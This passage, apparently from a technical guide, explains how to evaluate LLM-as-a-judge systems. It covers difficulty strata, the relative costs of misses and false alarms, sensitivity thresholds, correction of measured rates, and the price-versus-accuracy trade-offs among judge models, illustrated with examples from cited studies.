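Comparing easy and hard items means little if the items were labeled "hard" using the same result being compared. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a task differed from the model's most common one. Yagubyan calls a task easy if this flip rate is below 10% and hard otherwise. The average flip rate is 2.9% on the 14 easy tasks and 23.6% on the 15 hard ones, which Yagubyan presents as evidence that hard questions make judges unstable. But because the tasks were sorted by flip rate, the hard group was certain to have a higher average.

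Comparing types of task would avoid the circularity, and the paper reports that categories such as coding or ethics explain about 31% of the variation in flip rates. But with ten categories and only 29 tasks, categories unrelated to instability would explain about 32% on average (if each task counts once). The paper's significance tests for categories were also inconclusive.

The 13.6% figure comes from pairs that Yagubyan deliberately made close in quality. The models gave the two sets of answers average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The Bradley–Terry model predicts frequent flips for such pairs, so the figure applies to a stress test rather than a typical workload.

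Sorting items by whether the annotators were unanimous has a subtler form of the same problem. Suppose again that three annotators are each independently right on 80% of yes-or-no items, and that they find every item equally hard. Their majority is right on 98.5% of the items where all three agree and on 80% of the items where they split. A judge that never makes a mistake would therefore score 98.5% on the first group and 80% on the second, entirely because of errors in the reference labels. Using a separate set of annotators to decide which items are hard prevents this.

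### Building and reporting strata

Groups like these are called strata. It is best to define them before running any judge, using features that don't depend on the candidate judges' verdicts. Topic, length, language and the need to consult a second document all work, as do planted errors, because the team knows where they are. For checking facts, the number of digits and negations may also be useful, since in the study of summaries they helped to predict which items were easy for people and hard for judges. The prediction was weak, so these features are better for forming groups than for deciding about single items.

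Three or four strata are usually enough, because each needs its own labels. With 50 items and 75% agreement, the standard error is 6 points. If the main aim is a precise overall figure, the number of labels in a stratum should be proportional to:

share in use × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the judge's expected agreement there. If 15% of the refund company's replies are hard, a random 200 would contain about 30 of them. For judge A, the formula gives 67 hard replies and 133 easy ones, which lowers the standard error of the overall figure from 1.7 points to 1.5. To compare A and B on hard replies alone, the company would want at least 100.

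Differences between strata can also arise by chance. In the six sets of 100 items that He and colleagues labelled, agreement with their judge ranged from 89% to 95%. A judge equally accurate on all six would produce differences at least that large more than half the time. By contrast, the wide gap between criteria that Reese and colleagues found in their study of chatbots and psychosis persisted when the three judges decided by majority vote. The majority's kappa was 0.97 on the best criterion but only 0.34 on whether a chatbot had embellished a user's delusion.

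For a stratum where nearly all the labels are the same, the team should report the counts, since kappa is uninformative there.

The refund company's report could look like this, with invented figures for the annotators:

| | Labelled replies | Share of log | Agreement between annotators | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 85% | 95% | 97% | 93% |
| Hard | 100 | 15% | 74% | 60% | 75% |
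| Weighted to the log | 200 | 100% | 92% | 91.5% | 90.3% |

Without weights, B would lead by 84% to 78.5%. A's weighted lead of about one point is well within the margin of error, so the company could reasonably choose B for its results on hard replies, especially if it expects more of them.

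## Weighing the mistakes that matter most

Suppose the refund company also wants to catch replies that promise a refund to a customer who isn't entitled to one. It has labels for 1,000 replies, 100 of which contain such a promise, and is choosing between two new judges. "Yes" now means that the reply breaks the rule, so a false negative is a missed violation and a false positive is a false alarm.

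| | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70 | 30 | 10 | 70% | 98.9% | 96% | 0.76 |
| Judge B | 90 | 10 | 30 | 90% | 96.7% | 96% | 0.80 |

Sensitivity here is the share of violations a judge catches, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies it doesn't flag. Each judge makes 40 mistakes, so their accuracy is the same, and their kappas are close. But judge A misses three times as many violations as judge B.

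### Putting a price on each mistake

The company can compare the judges by what their mistakes would cost:

expected cost = misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

If an improper promise costs the company $20 and checking a false alarm takes $1 of staff time, A's mistakes cost 30 × 20 + 10 × 1 = $610 and B's cost $230. For a minor rule, such as a missing greeting, a miss might cost $1 and holding back a good reply $5, because a customer has to wait. The same numbers of mistakes would then cost $80 for A and $160 for B.

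The choice depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. B catches 20 more violations than A and raises 20 more false alarms, so B is better whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm. A team that can't say exactly how bad each mistake is can often still tell which is worse.

The break-even ratio changes with prevalence. Suppose only 10 of every 1,000 replies in the log contain an improper promise, and each judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. B catches 9 violations to A's 7, but raises 33 false alarms to A's 11. B is now the better choice only if a miss is more than 11 times as harmful as a false alarm. The company should therefore take the error rates from the validation set and the prevalence from the log.

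Choosing a judge by a standard measure also means accepting how that measure weights misses against false alarms. Accuracy weights them equally. Balanced accuracy weights a miss (1 − prevalence)/prevalence times as heavily as a false alarm, which is 9 times when 10% of items are violations. In the comparison by Collot and colleagues, one judge found 16 more violations than the other but raised 64 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than 4 times as bad as a false alarm. Violations made up 8.3% of their items, so balanced accuracy weighted a miss about 11 times as heavily as a false alarm, and that judge scored higher. Collot and colleagues advise teams to look at the separate error rates too, since a safety team may care mostly about misses.

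Some misses can also do more harm than others. If B's 10 misses included every improper promise above $500, B could still be the more expensive judge. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), the researchers plant errors in records of medical agents' work, grade each error by its potential harm, and count misses at the highest grade separately.

The choice of penalties for different mistakes can determine which judge scores best. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of judges that check claims against evidence, compares set-ups under three sets of penalties. All three penalize a judge most heavily for picking a side when the evidence conflicts. On one dataset, a more cautious set-up lost its advantage when that mistake was penalized the same as any other wrong verdict.

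### Setting a minimum sensitivity

Some mistakes cause harm that is too uncertain or too serious to put a number on. A team can then set a minimum sensitivity, discard every judge below it, and choose the remaining judge with the fewest false alarms. Suppose a third judge, C, misses only 4 of the 100 violations but raises 90 false alarms. A minimum of 85% rules out A, and the team would choose B because it raises only 30 false alarms. A minimum of 95% rules out B as well, leaving only C.

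This rule does not count sensitivity above the minimum in a model's favor. C catches 6 more violations than B but raises 60 more false alarms, so its mistakes cost less if a miss costs more than 10 times as much as a false alarm. At the earlier costs of $20 per miss and $1 per false alarm, C's mistakes would cost $170, the least of the three, although its accuracy is only 90.6%. If the company knows these costs, it should use them to check that its minimum is sensible.

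The minimum should also apply to the lower end of the interval, because sensitivity is usually estimated from few violations. B caught 90 of 100 violations, which gives a 95% interval from about 83% to 94%, so its true sensitivity could be below 85%. If a judge catches every violation in the sample, the sample must still contain at least 35 violations for the lower end of the interval to reach 90%.

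### Moving the threshold

A, B and C could be one judge with three different cutoffs. The judge would score each reply from 0 to 10 for how likely it is to contain an improper promise, and the company would choose the cutoff. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* also uses this method for models that have no threshold of their own.

| Flag replies that score | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Violations among replies this cut-off adds |
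|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 70 | 30 | 10 | 70 of 80 (88%) |
| 5 or more | 90 | 10 | 30 | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| 3 or more | 96 | 4 | 90 | 6 of 66 (9%) |

If p is the probability that a reply is a violation, flagging it costs (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm on average, and leaving it alone costs p × the cost of a miss. These are equal at the threshold that *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives for decisions of this kind:

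threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a false alarm costs $1 and a miss costs $20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, so the company should flag scores of 3 or more. If a miss costs only $5, the threshold rises to 17%, and the company should flag only scores of 5 or more. If a false alarm costs $5 and a miss $1, the threshold is 83%, and the company should flag only scores of 7 or more.

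The company has to estimate these probabilities from labelled replies, since a judge's score of 3 out of 10 need not mean a 30% chance of a violation. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of judges for occupational tasks, counted an answer as acceptable if it scored at least 7. Applying that cut-off to the judges' raw scores misstated the share of acceptable answers by a median of 24 percentage points, and by 58 in the worst case. Removing each judge's average offset still left a median error of 11 points.

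### High agreement, few failures caught

Language model judges often accept bad outputs, and high agreement with human annotators can hide this when bad outputs are rare. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with those rates would be 91% accurate, slightly below the roughly 92.5% it would get by accepting everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16% of the valid feedback, so its accuracy would be only about 82%.

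Jain and colleagues then combined the 14 judges' votes and set a threshold for rejection. When four votes were enough to reject an item, the group rejected 30.9% of invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% under majority vote. After the researchers repaired badly formatted verdicts, the four-vote rule's estimates of each model's share of valid feedback were off by at most 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for majority vote. The group still accepted about seven in ten invalid items, but the valid items it rejected nearly offset them, which kept the estimates close. The rule is therefore much better for measuring a model than for filtering its output.

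A strict voting rule also helped in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, where judges were more lenient than clinicians. Requiring all four judges to approve an answer roughly halved the number of wrongly lenient verdicts. But the stricter clinician still disagreed with about a quarter of the judges' unanimous verdicts.

The minimal-pair study shows the same trade-off between two ways of asking one model. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, the judges that agreed well with people but missed most faulty English pairs had to choose the better sentence of each pair. The researchers also had them rate each sentence separately and flagged a pair if the supposedly correct sentence did not score higher. The published rates imply roughly these counts for every 100 faulty pairs:

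| | Faulty pairs caught | Good pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, choosing a sentence | 9 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rating each sentence | 39 | 170 |
| One person | 47 | 250 |

By these figures, having a model choose between sentences is best if a miss is less than about 5 times as bad as a false alarm, and using one person is best only if a miss is more than about 10 times as bad. These ratios are rough because the English data contained only 19 faulty pairs. In Quebec French, with 112 faulty pairs, the models that chose between sentences did better, catching 38% to 46% of them, compared with 50% for one person.

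Counting false alarms also understates the harm in this case. The language models that the benchmark tests were 18.9 points less accurate on the good pairs that Gemini's ratings flagged than on the other good pairs. Removing all the flagged pairs raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random left the scores unchanged. The models' ranking barely changed, so a team that only wants a ranking could accept these errors, but a team that wants to know how much grammar the models have mastered would overestimate it.

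### Different mistakes at nearly the same accuracy

Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026), in *UDHRBench*, asked four chatbots 1,124 questions about the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Experts labelled the answers, and four judges then decided whether each answer was aligned with the Declaration or misaligned. "Yes" means misaligned here. These are the results when the prompt named principles such as dignity and non-discrimination:

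| Judge | Missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 112 | 252 | 90% | 89% | 89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 229 | 153 | 79% | 93% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 198 | 195 | 82% | 91% | 88% |
| Fanar | 318 | 16 | 26% | 99% | 85% |

The first three judges are within a point of each other on accuracy, but Grok misses twice as many violations as GPT-4o-mini. Raad and colleagues report that every judge except GPT-4o-mini had more misses than false alarms with every prompt. This is clearly true of Grok and Fanar, but Gemini's mistakes were almost evenly split, and with the shortest prompt it had more false alarms (224) than misses (189).

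Fanar, a Qatari model, looks better in this table than it would in use. Its safety filter blocked many requests, so Fanar judged 80% of the aligned answers but only 39% of the misaligned ones. If the blocked misaligned answers count as misses, its sensitivity falls from 26% to 10%.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt acted partly like a change in the threshold for flagging a violation. Fanar became stricter and caught 45% of the violations it judged. The other three models became more lenient, with fewer false alarms and more misses. For Gemini, this was an improvement under most weightings of the two errors, since it raised 50 fewer false alarms and missed only 8 more violations.

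The table excludes answers that the experts labeled partially aligned. Raad and colleagues gave 711 of these answers to the judge models, which could only label them aligned or misaligned. GPT-4o-mini labeled 62% of them misaligned, while Fanar labeled 91% aligned. Neither label is correct for these answers, but a team that wants to catch partial violations should prefer the stricter judge.

A judge can also err heavily on the side of caution. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a judge of medical answers caught every answer that most of the human raters considered unsafe. But it called 44% of the 120 answers unsafe, while the human majority called 6.7% unsafe, so only 15% of its warnings agreed with the human majority. That may be acceptable if a clinician reviews each warning, but the judge's 44% is useless without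 correction as a measure of how often the medical model is unsafe.

Sensitivity can matter more on one criterion than on the others. Reese and colleagues' study of chatbots and psychosis uses seven yes-or-no criteria. The researchers consider a referral to professional help arguably the most important, and their best judge matched the human consensus perfectly on whether it was missing. Agreement was poor on whether a reply embellished a delusion, though embellishment can also be dangerous. When a user believed that hostile forces were trying to kill them, one model advised them to create a protective barrier.

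A kappa of 0.34 on the embellishment criterion doesn't show whether the judges miss replies that embellish a delusion or flag too many. The sample is also small, with 64 replies per criterion. If 16 of them embellished a delusion and a judge caught all 16, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would still extend down to 81%. A team planning to rely on this criterion would need more replies. It would probably also need labels from raters with more expertise, because the human raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training.

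### Correcting a measured rate

A judge's two error rates also determine how far its measured rate is from the true one:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Judge A catches 70% of the 10% of replies that are violations and flags 1.1% of the other 90%, so it reports a rate of 8%. Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

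For judge A, this is (0.08 + 0.989 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.989 − 1) = 10%. This result has to be right because the error rates come from the same 1,000 replies. The formula is useful for new replies. If A flags 15% of next month's replies, the corrected estimate is about 20%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

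*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee and colleagues, also derives the direction of the bias. A judge overstates the rate when the true rate is below (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity) and understates it above that threshold. The threshold is 3.6% for judge A and 25% for judge B, so when the true rate is 10%, A understates it at 8% and B overstates it at 12%.

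A judge that makes only one kind of mistake gives a bound without any correction. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), "yes" means that a model has merged two versions of a program acceptably. The judge accepted none of the 111 bad merges but rejected 64 of the 181 good ones. It therefore measured a success rate of 40% when the true rate was 62%, and the researchers treat its figures as lower bounds. (With 111 bad merges, the true share of bad merges it accepts could still be about 3%.)

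The correction can change a study's findings. In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a model labelled Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency by purpose. The correction lowered the share of promotional posts from 23.9% to 15.0% and the share of educational posts from 23.3% to 19.5%. But the corrected educational share was 12.7% when the researchers used only the first annotator's labels and 24.0% when they used only the second's. The formula estimates how often the annotators would say yes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that any errors in the annotators' labels carry over into the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity.

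### How precise the corrected rate is

Lee and colleagues also give an interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Apart from small adjustments for sample size, the standard error is:

√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ] / (sens + spec − 1)

Here p is the observed rate on n new items, θ is the corrected rate, and the validation set has m₁ true yeses and m₀ true noes. If judge A flags 8% of 10,000 new replies, the corrected rate is 10%, with an interval from about 8% to 12%. An interval based only on the judge's verdicts would run from 7.5% to 8.5% and exclude the true rate. If the validation set had contained only 200 replies, 20 of them violations, the corrected interval would run from about 6% to 14%.

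Most of the uncertainty about judge A comes from its sensitivity, which the company measured on only 100 violations. The method of Lee and colleagues would split 1,000 labels into about 310 violations and 690 other replies, and narrow the interval from ±1.8 points to ±1.5. The company must not take the extra violations from replies that judge A flagged, because that would overstate A's sensitivity. The medical study with the overcautious judge avoided this problem by choosing extra cases based on the question and the prompt.

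Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. That example is unusually favourable because the corrected rate is zero and the interval can't extend below it. With the same judge and a true rate of 50%, 200 labels give an interval about 18 points wide. In their test on Chatbot Arena votes, the intervals for six models' win rates averaged 18 to 27 points wide and contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time.

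The judge may add little to the human labels. If the company's 1,000 labels came from a random sample, they alone would give an estimate of 10% ± 1.9 points. Adding the judge's verdicts on 10,000 replies narrows this only to ± 1.8. Lee and colleagues prove that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, a judge below about 85% on both can't improve on the same number of human labels, however many items it grades. At 90%, it helps only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%.

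The larger benefit comes from reusing the labels. Even if next month's rate is different, the company can correct it with this month's sensitivity and specificity, as long as those two measures haven't changed. They may well change if the new replies are harder to judge.

### When the correction fails

Rare behaviour is hard to measure even when a judge has good error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% to find similar pairs of comments in reviews of scientific papers. The judge would flag 3.2% of pairs even if none were similar, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. That figure comes from 3 mistakes on 94 pairs. An observed rate of 5% would be corrected to 2.2%, or to 4.6% if the judge had made only 1 mistake.

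The overcautious medical judge is a more extreme case. On a second set of answers, its specificity was 55%, with an interval from 42% to 67%. Correcting the first set's observed unsafe rate of 44% with a specificity of 55% gives about −2%, and using 67% gives 16%. The unsafe rate according to humans was 6.7%.

The formula can't help if the judge never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a food-ordering assistant whose automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers found 23 defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge reported a suspected bug in 125, but the check didn't use the judge's quality scores and failed a conversation only for technical errors. A team should therefore measure the sensitivity of both the judge's raw verdict and the decision the team acts on.

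The correction is riskiest when comparing systems, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. Suppose two assistants both make improper promises in 10% of replies, but the new one words them more subtly, so judge A catches only 50% of its violations. A flags 8% of the old assistant's replies and 6% of the new one's. If the company corrects both figures with the old assistant's error rates, it gets 10% and 7.1%. The correction widens a false gap of 2 points to 2.9, because it divides the gap by (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

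Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger error of this kind in real data. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put Gemma 33 points behind (interval 19 to 49). The judge's sensitivity and specificity, which would add up to 1 if it were guessing, added up to 1.38 for Qwen's answers and 1.09 for Gemma's.

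Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++, another method Fiedler tested, starts from each model's human-labelled average and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on further items, relying less on the judge when the judge is poor. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points, and its interval excluded the true lead of 4.8.

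A judge can have different error rates for two systems without favouring either. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) notes that a new version of an agent may solve tasks whose solutions are harder to recognise. The judge's sensitivity is then lower for the new version, even if it treats both versions identically on every task.

Fiedler recommends estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for each system before sharing them, and reporting the difference with an interval. An interval that includes zero is not enough to justify sharing. On maths questions, the judge's error rates showed no clear difference between the two models, whose true accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. With only 20 violations from each assistant, the standard error of the difference in judge A's sensitivity would be about 15 points, so the company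 could easily miss the drop from 70% to 50%.

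## What a larger judge costs and what it adds

Paying for a larger model is the simplest way to try to reduce a judge's mistakes. It makes sense if the larger model costs less than the mistakes it would prevent, and if spending the same money on human labels wouldn't help more.

### The price of one verdict

Model providers charge by the token, usually with a higher price for output than for input:

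price of a call = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Many models also reason before they answer, and providers generally charge for this reasoning as output even if they don't show it. Suppose the refund company uses a model that costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens:

| Set-up | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, short explanation | 1,500 | 100 | $0.004 |
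| The same with 900 tokens of hidden reasoning | 1,500 | 1,000 | $0.013 |
| Two replies compared in both orders, with reasoning | 4,000 | 2,000 | $0.028 |
| One reply judged three times, with reasoning | 4,500 | 3,000 | $0.039 |
| One reply on four criteria, one call each, with reasoning | 6,000 | 4,000 | $0.052 |

The first and last rows use the same model, but the price differs by a factor of 13. Hidden reasoning alone more than triples the price, and *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) shows that the accuracy gained from the extra tokens varies between benchmarks.

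Judging all the criteria in one call saves less than the drop in the number of calls suggests, because the judge still has to reason about each criterion. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, it cut the cost by about 45% for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash and by 18% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's saving may be smaller partly because the reseller charged 1.34 times the developer's list price for one run and 1.70 times for the other. Estimating costs from the bill for a trial run is therefore safer than using a price list.

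Delay matters if a customer is waiting while the judge checks a reply, but not in an overnight evaluation. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured a median delay of 0.55 seconds for GPT-4.1 mini and 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, but one in twenty of Astra's verdicts took at least 3.86 seconds. If the company sends four calls to Astra at once and waits for all of them, there is about a 19% chance that at least one will be that slow, assuming delays are independent.

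The company also has to pay for validation. At $1 a label, which is what Zheng and colleagues paid per question, three labels on each of 500 replies cost $1,500. If the company grades 10,000 replies before it needs new labels, that adds $0.15 to each verdict, far more than the verdict itself costs with any model in the table. Over a million replies, it adds only $0.0015. The price of the model therefore matters mainly at high volume. A team that wants to try another judge can reuse its labels and pay only for the new verdicts, as long as the task is the same and it hasn't already used those labels to choose among many candidates.

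### Dropping candidates that another judge beats

A team that knows each candidate judge's price and error rate can plot one against the other. One judge "dominates" another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The team can drop every dominated judge without deciding how to weigh errors against price.

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, faced an unusually expensive version of this choice. Their benchmark asks AI agents to replicate machine-learning papers, and a judge checks each attempt against an average of 416 yes-or-no requirements. They compared five models with human grades on attempts at five papers:

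| Judge | F1 | Cost per attempt | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 | – |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 | o3-mini |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 | o3-mini, o1-mini |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 | – |

Random verdicts had an F1 of 0.49. Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini, which came within 0.01 of o1 for less than a tenth of the price. The results by type of requirement also gave little reason to pay for o1. Its F1 was 0.74 on whether the code looked correct and 0.84 on whether it had run, compared with 0.72 and 0.82 for o3-mini. On whether the results matched the paper, o3-mini was ahead, with 0.94 to 0.88. With only five papers, these small differences could easily be noise. (All five models are now old.)

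The high cost comes mostly from input, because the judge reread the paper, the rubric and up to ten files for every requirement. Grading each attempt used about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. When the researchers had the judge grade whole groups of requirements at once, the cost fell by a factor of ten and the total score for one test attempt hardly changed. A change like this can save more than switching models, but the researchers call the result preliminary and also saw cases where grading in groups worked badly.

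Whether one judge dominates another depends on the measure. Over all the judgments in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, GPT-5.6 was 1.1 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive judge tested, so GPT-5.6 dominates Astra on accuracy and price. But Astra changed its verdict least often when the answers swapped places, and it was the most accurate judge of final answers. A team that cares about consistency under swapping or accuracy on final answers should keep Astra on the chart.

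Whether a more expensive judge is more accurate also depends on the task. In the rubric study, Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 11 times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna overall, although their vendors sell both as fast, lower-priced models. Gemini was 9 points more accurate at grading chatbots' health advice but 2 points less accurate at grading chemistry answers, so a team would have no reason to choose it for chemistry.

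A lead of one or two points on 200 items may be due to chance, so a candidate that is only narrowly dominated is worth keeping until more items have been labeled.

### The price of an avoided mistake

The judges that remain on the chart get more expensive as they get more accurate. To choose between two of them, a team can calculate what it would pay for each mistake avoided:

cost per avoided mistake = extra price per verdict / reduction in the error rate

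Suppose a larger judge costs $0.02 more per verdict and makes 2 fewer mistakes per 100 verdicts. The company then pays $2 more per 100 verdicts, or $1 for each mistake avoided, so the larger judge is worth buying if a mistake costs the company more than $1. If misses and false alarms do different amounts of harm, the company should instead compare the extra price with the fall in the expected cost of mistakes.

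The cost per avoided mistake is only as precise as the estimated difference between the judges. If the larger judge leads by 5 percentage points on 200 items, the 95% interval might run from zero to 10 points. At an extra $0.02 per verdict, each avoided mistake costs 40 cents if the true lead is 5 points and 20 cents if it is 10. If the true lead is zero, the extra spending doesn't reduce mistakes.

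Avoiding a wrong verdict can cost very little. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 was right on 69.9% of JudgeBench items and cost at most $0.29 per 1,000 verdicts. GPT-5.6 with reasoning was right on 93.4% and cost $6.76 per 1,000. GPT-5.6 therefore made 235 fewer mistakes per 1,000 verdicts for about $6.50 more, which is less than 3 cents per mistake avoided. In most uses, a wrong verdict does at least that much harm.

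The same calculation gives a very different result for PaperBench. o1 was right on 84% of requirements and o3-mini on 83%, so using o1 avoids about 4 mistakes per attempt for an extra $764, or roughly $180 each. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 12 hours to grade an attempt, at $100 an hour. If the expert made no mistakes, replacing o3-mini with the expert would avoid about 71 mistakes for an extra $1,134, or $16 each. Even if grading took 30 hours, each avoided mistake would cost about $41.

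A mixture of expert and o3-mini grading dominates o1, although no single candidate does. If experts graded two thirds of the attempts and o3-mini graded the rest, they would be right on about 94% of requirements, at an average of $830 per attempt. Before buying the most expensive judge, it's worth checking whether including some human grading would give more accurate results for the same money.

Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) also chose a judge that did not have the highest F1. In *Idea2Plan*, they tested how well models turn research ideas into research plans, with judges answering yes-or-no questions about each plan. On 30 plans graded by people, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.937 at $0.17 per plan, o4-mini had 0.887 at $0.10, and GPT-4.1-mini had 0.821 at $0.01. The researchers chose o4-mini but did not explain why in their account of the test.

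Using GPT-5 would have cost about $1,300 more for the roughly 19,000 plans in their main experiment. That seems reasonable, since 14% of o4-mini's yeses were wrong, compared with 8% of GPT-5's. Both models were also among those under evaluation, and GPT-5 scored highest. That could be a reason to avoid GPT-5 as the judge, but being under evaluation would count against o4-mini too.

### How agreement grows with size

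These comparisons mix models of different sizes, generations and makers. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, isolated the effect of size by giving the same prompt to six models from one family, Qwen2.5. They measured agreement with human votes on 6,500 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. They also used the judges to rank 26 systems, with 250 questions per system, and compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's:

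| Parameters | Agreement with votes | Spearman correlation of the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 36% | 0.09 |
| 1.5 billion | 37% | 0.33 |
| 3 billion | 42% | 0.82 |
| 7 billion | 45% | 0.83 |
| 32 billion | 48% | 0.90 |
| 72 billion | 50% | 0.88 |

The agreement figures are low partly because ties count as a third answer, so random guessing gets 33%. The models below 7 billion parameters did no better than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

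In the last two rows, the 72-billion model has a two-point lead in agreement over the 32-billion one, which is probably real because each agreement figure has a standard error of 0.6 points. The rank correlations have standard errors of 0.05 and 0.07, too large to show which model ranks systems better, because a ranking of 26 systems is a less precise measure than an average over 6,500 votes. The larger model may still rank better, but a team that only needs a ranking has no evidence of that here and would pay about 1.6 times as much per token.

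Salinas and colleagues then asked how much a team could gain by changing everything else about a judge. They combined seven open-weight models with 80 prompts, four temperatures (a setting for how random the output is) and a choice of one or both answer orders, which makes 4,480 judges. To save money, they ran the search in three rounds:

1. Test all 4,480 judges on 400 pairs.
2. Test the best 1,200 on 1,200 pairs.
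3. Test the best 400 on 3,548 pairs.

"Best" was based on both agreement and cost. Judges that no other judge dominated ranked first, then those that only the first group dominated, and so on.

The search took 4.65 million verdicts and cost about $2,100. Salinas and colleagues estimate that testing the same number of judges by the methods of two popular leaderboards would cost about $2 million. They credit the saving to measuring agreement instead of rank correlation and to dropping weak judges early. By their figures, those two changes reduce the number of verdicts by a factor of about 15. The remaining factor of more than 60 comes from cheaper verdicts, because the $2 million estimate assumes a commercial model's prices.

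The choice of model had the largest effect on agreement, but the output format mattered almost as much. The best format was a score from 0 to 10 for each answer. Showing the judge the answers in both orders also increased agreement. Asking for an explanation, or for the judge's own answer to the question, reduced agreement and added output tokens. That finding may not hold for models trained to reason, which the search didn't include.

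For each of three size limits, the researchers took the judge that had done best in the search and tested it on new data:

| Judge | Agreement, new Arena votes | Agreement, PandaLM test | Rank correlation, Arena-Hard | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (under 10 billion) | 45% | 67% | 0.81 | $0.21 |
| Medium (up to 32 billion) | 47% | 78% | 0.93 | $0.48 |
| Large (up to 72 billion) | 49% | 76% | 0.86 | $0.48 |

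The large judge did better on the kind of data used in the search, and the medium one did better on the other two tests. The difference in rank correlation is within the margin of error, and the paper gives no margin for the PandaLM test, so these results don't establish that the medium judge is better. But there was no consistent gain beyond medium size. The medium judge cost as much as the large one, presumably because its set-up used more tokens.

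For comparison, GPT-4o mini with a standard judge prompt reached 50% on the Arena votes at $1.20 per 1,000 verdicts, and GPT-4 reached a rank correlation of 0.90 on Arena-Hard at $50. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so a team today should expect different numbers. It can still copy the search, which would be much smaller with three models and five prompts.

A higher price doesn't guarantee different mistakes, either. The rubric study collected 84 items on which a very cheap classifier had been confidently wrong. The three standard judges repeated its answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, and the higher-priced models from the same three vendors did so in 94.8%. The OpenAI model cost 8 times as much as the cheaper one and the Google model 3 times as much. (For Google and DeepSeek, the higher-priced model was also the older one.)

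### Several small judges in place of several large ones

A team can also try to make up for small judges by using more of them. Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *AsymmetryZero*, compared two juries of five open-weight models, one of large models and one of models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Both juries decided by majority vote whether the work of four AI agents met the same criteria. The small jury cost $0.0019 per criterion and the large one $0.064, a saving of 97%. (The figures in the paper's abstract imply about 95%.)

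The small and large juries reached the same decision on 84% of criteria on average, and gave the same score to between 70% and 87% of the tasks. The small judges disagreed with one another more often, splitting three to two on 31% of criteria, compared with 9% for the large judges. Looram and colleagues conclude that the small jury can't replace the large one where individual decisions matter, though it may be good enough for cheap monitoring of overall results.

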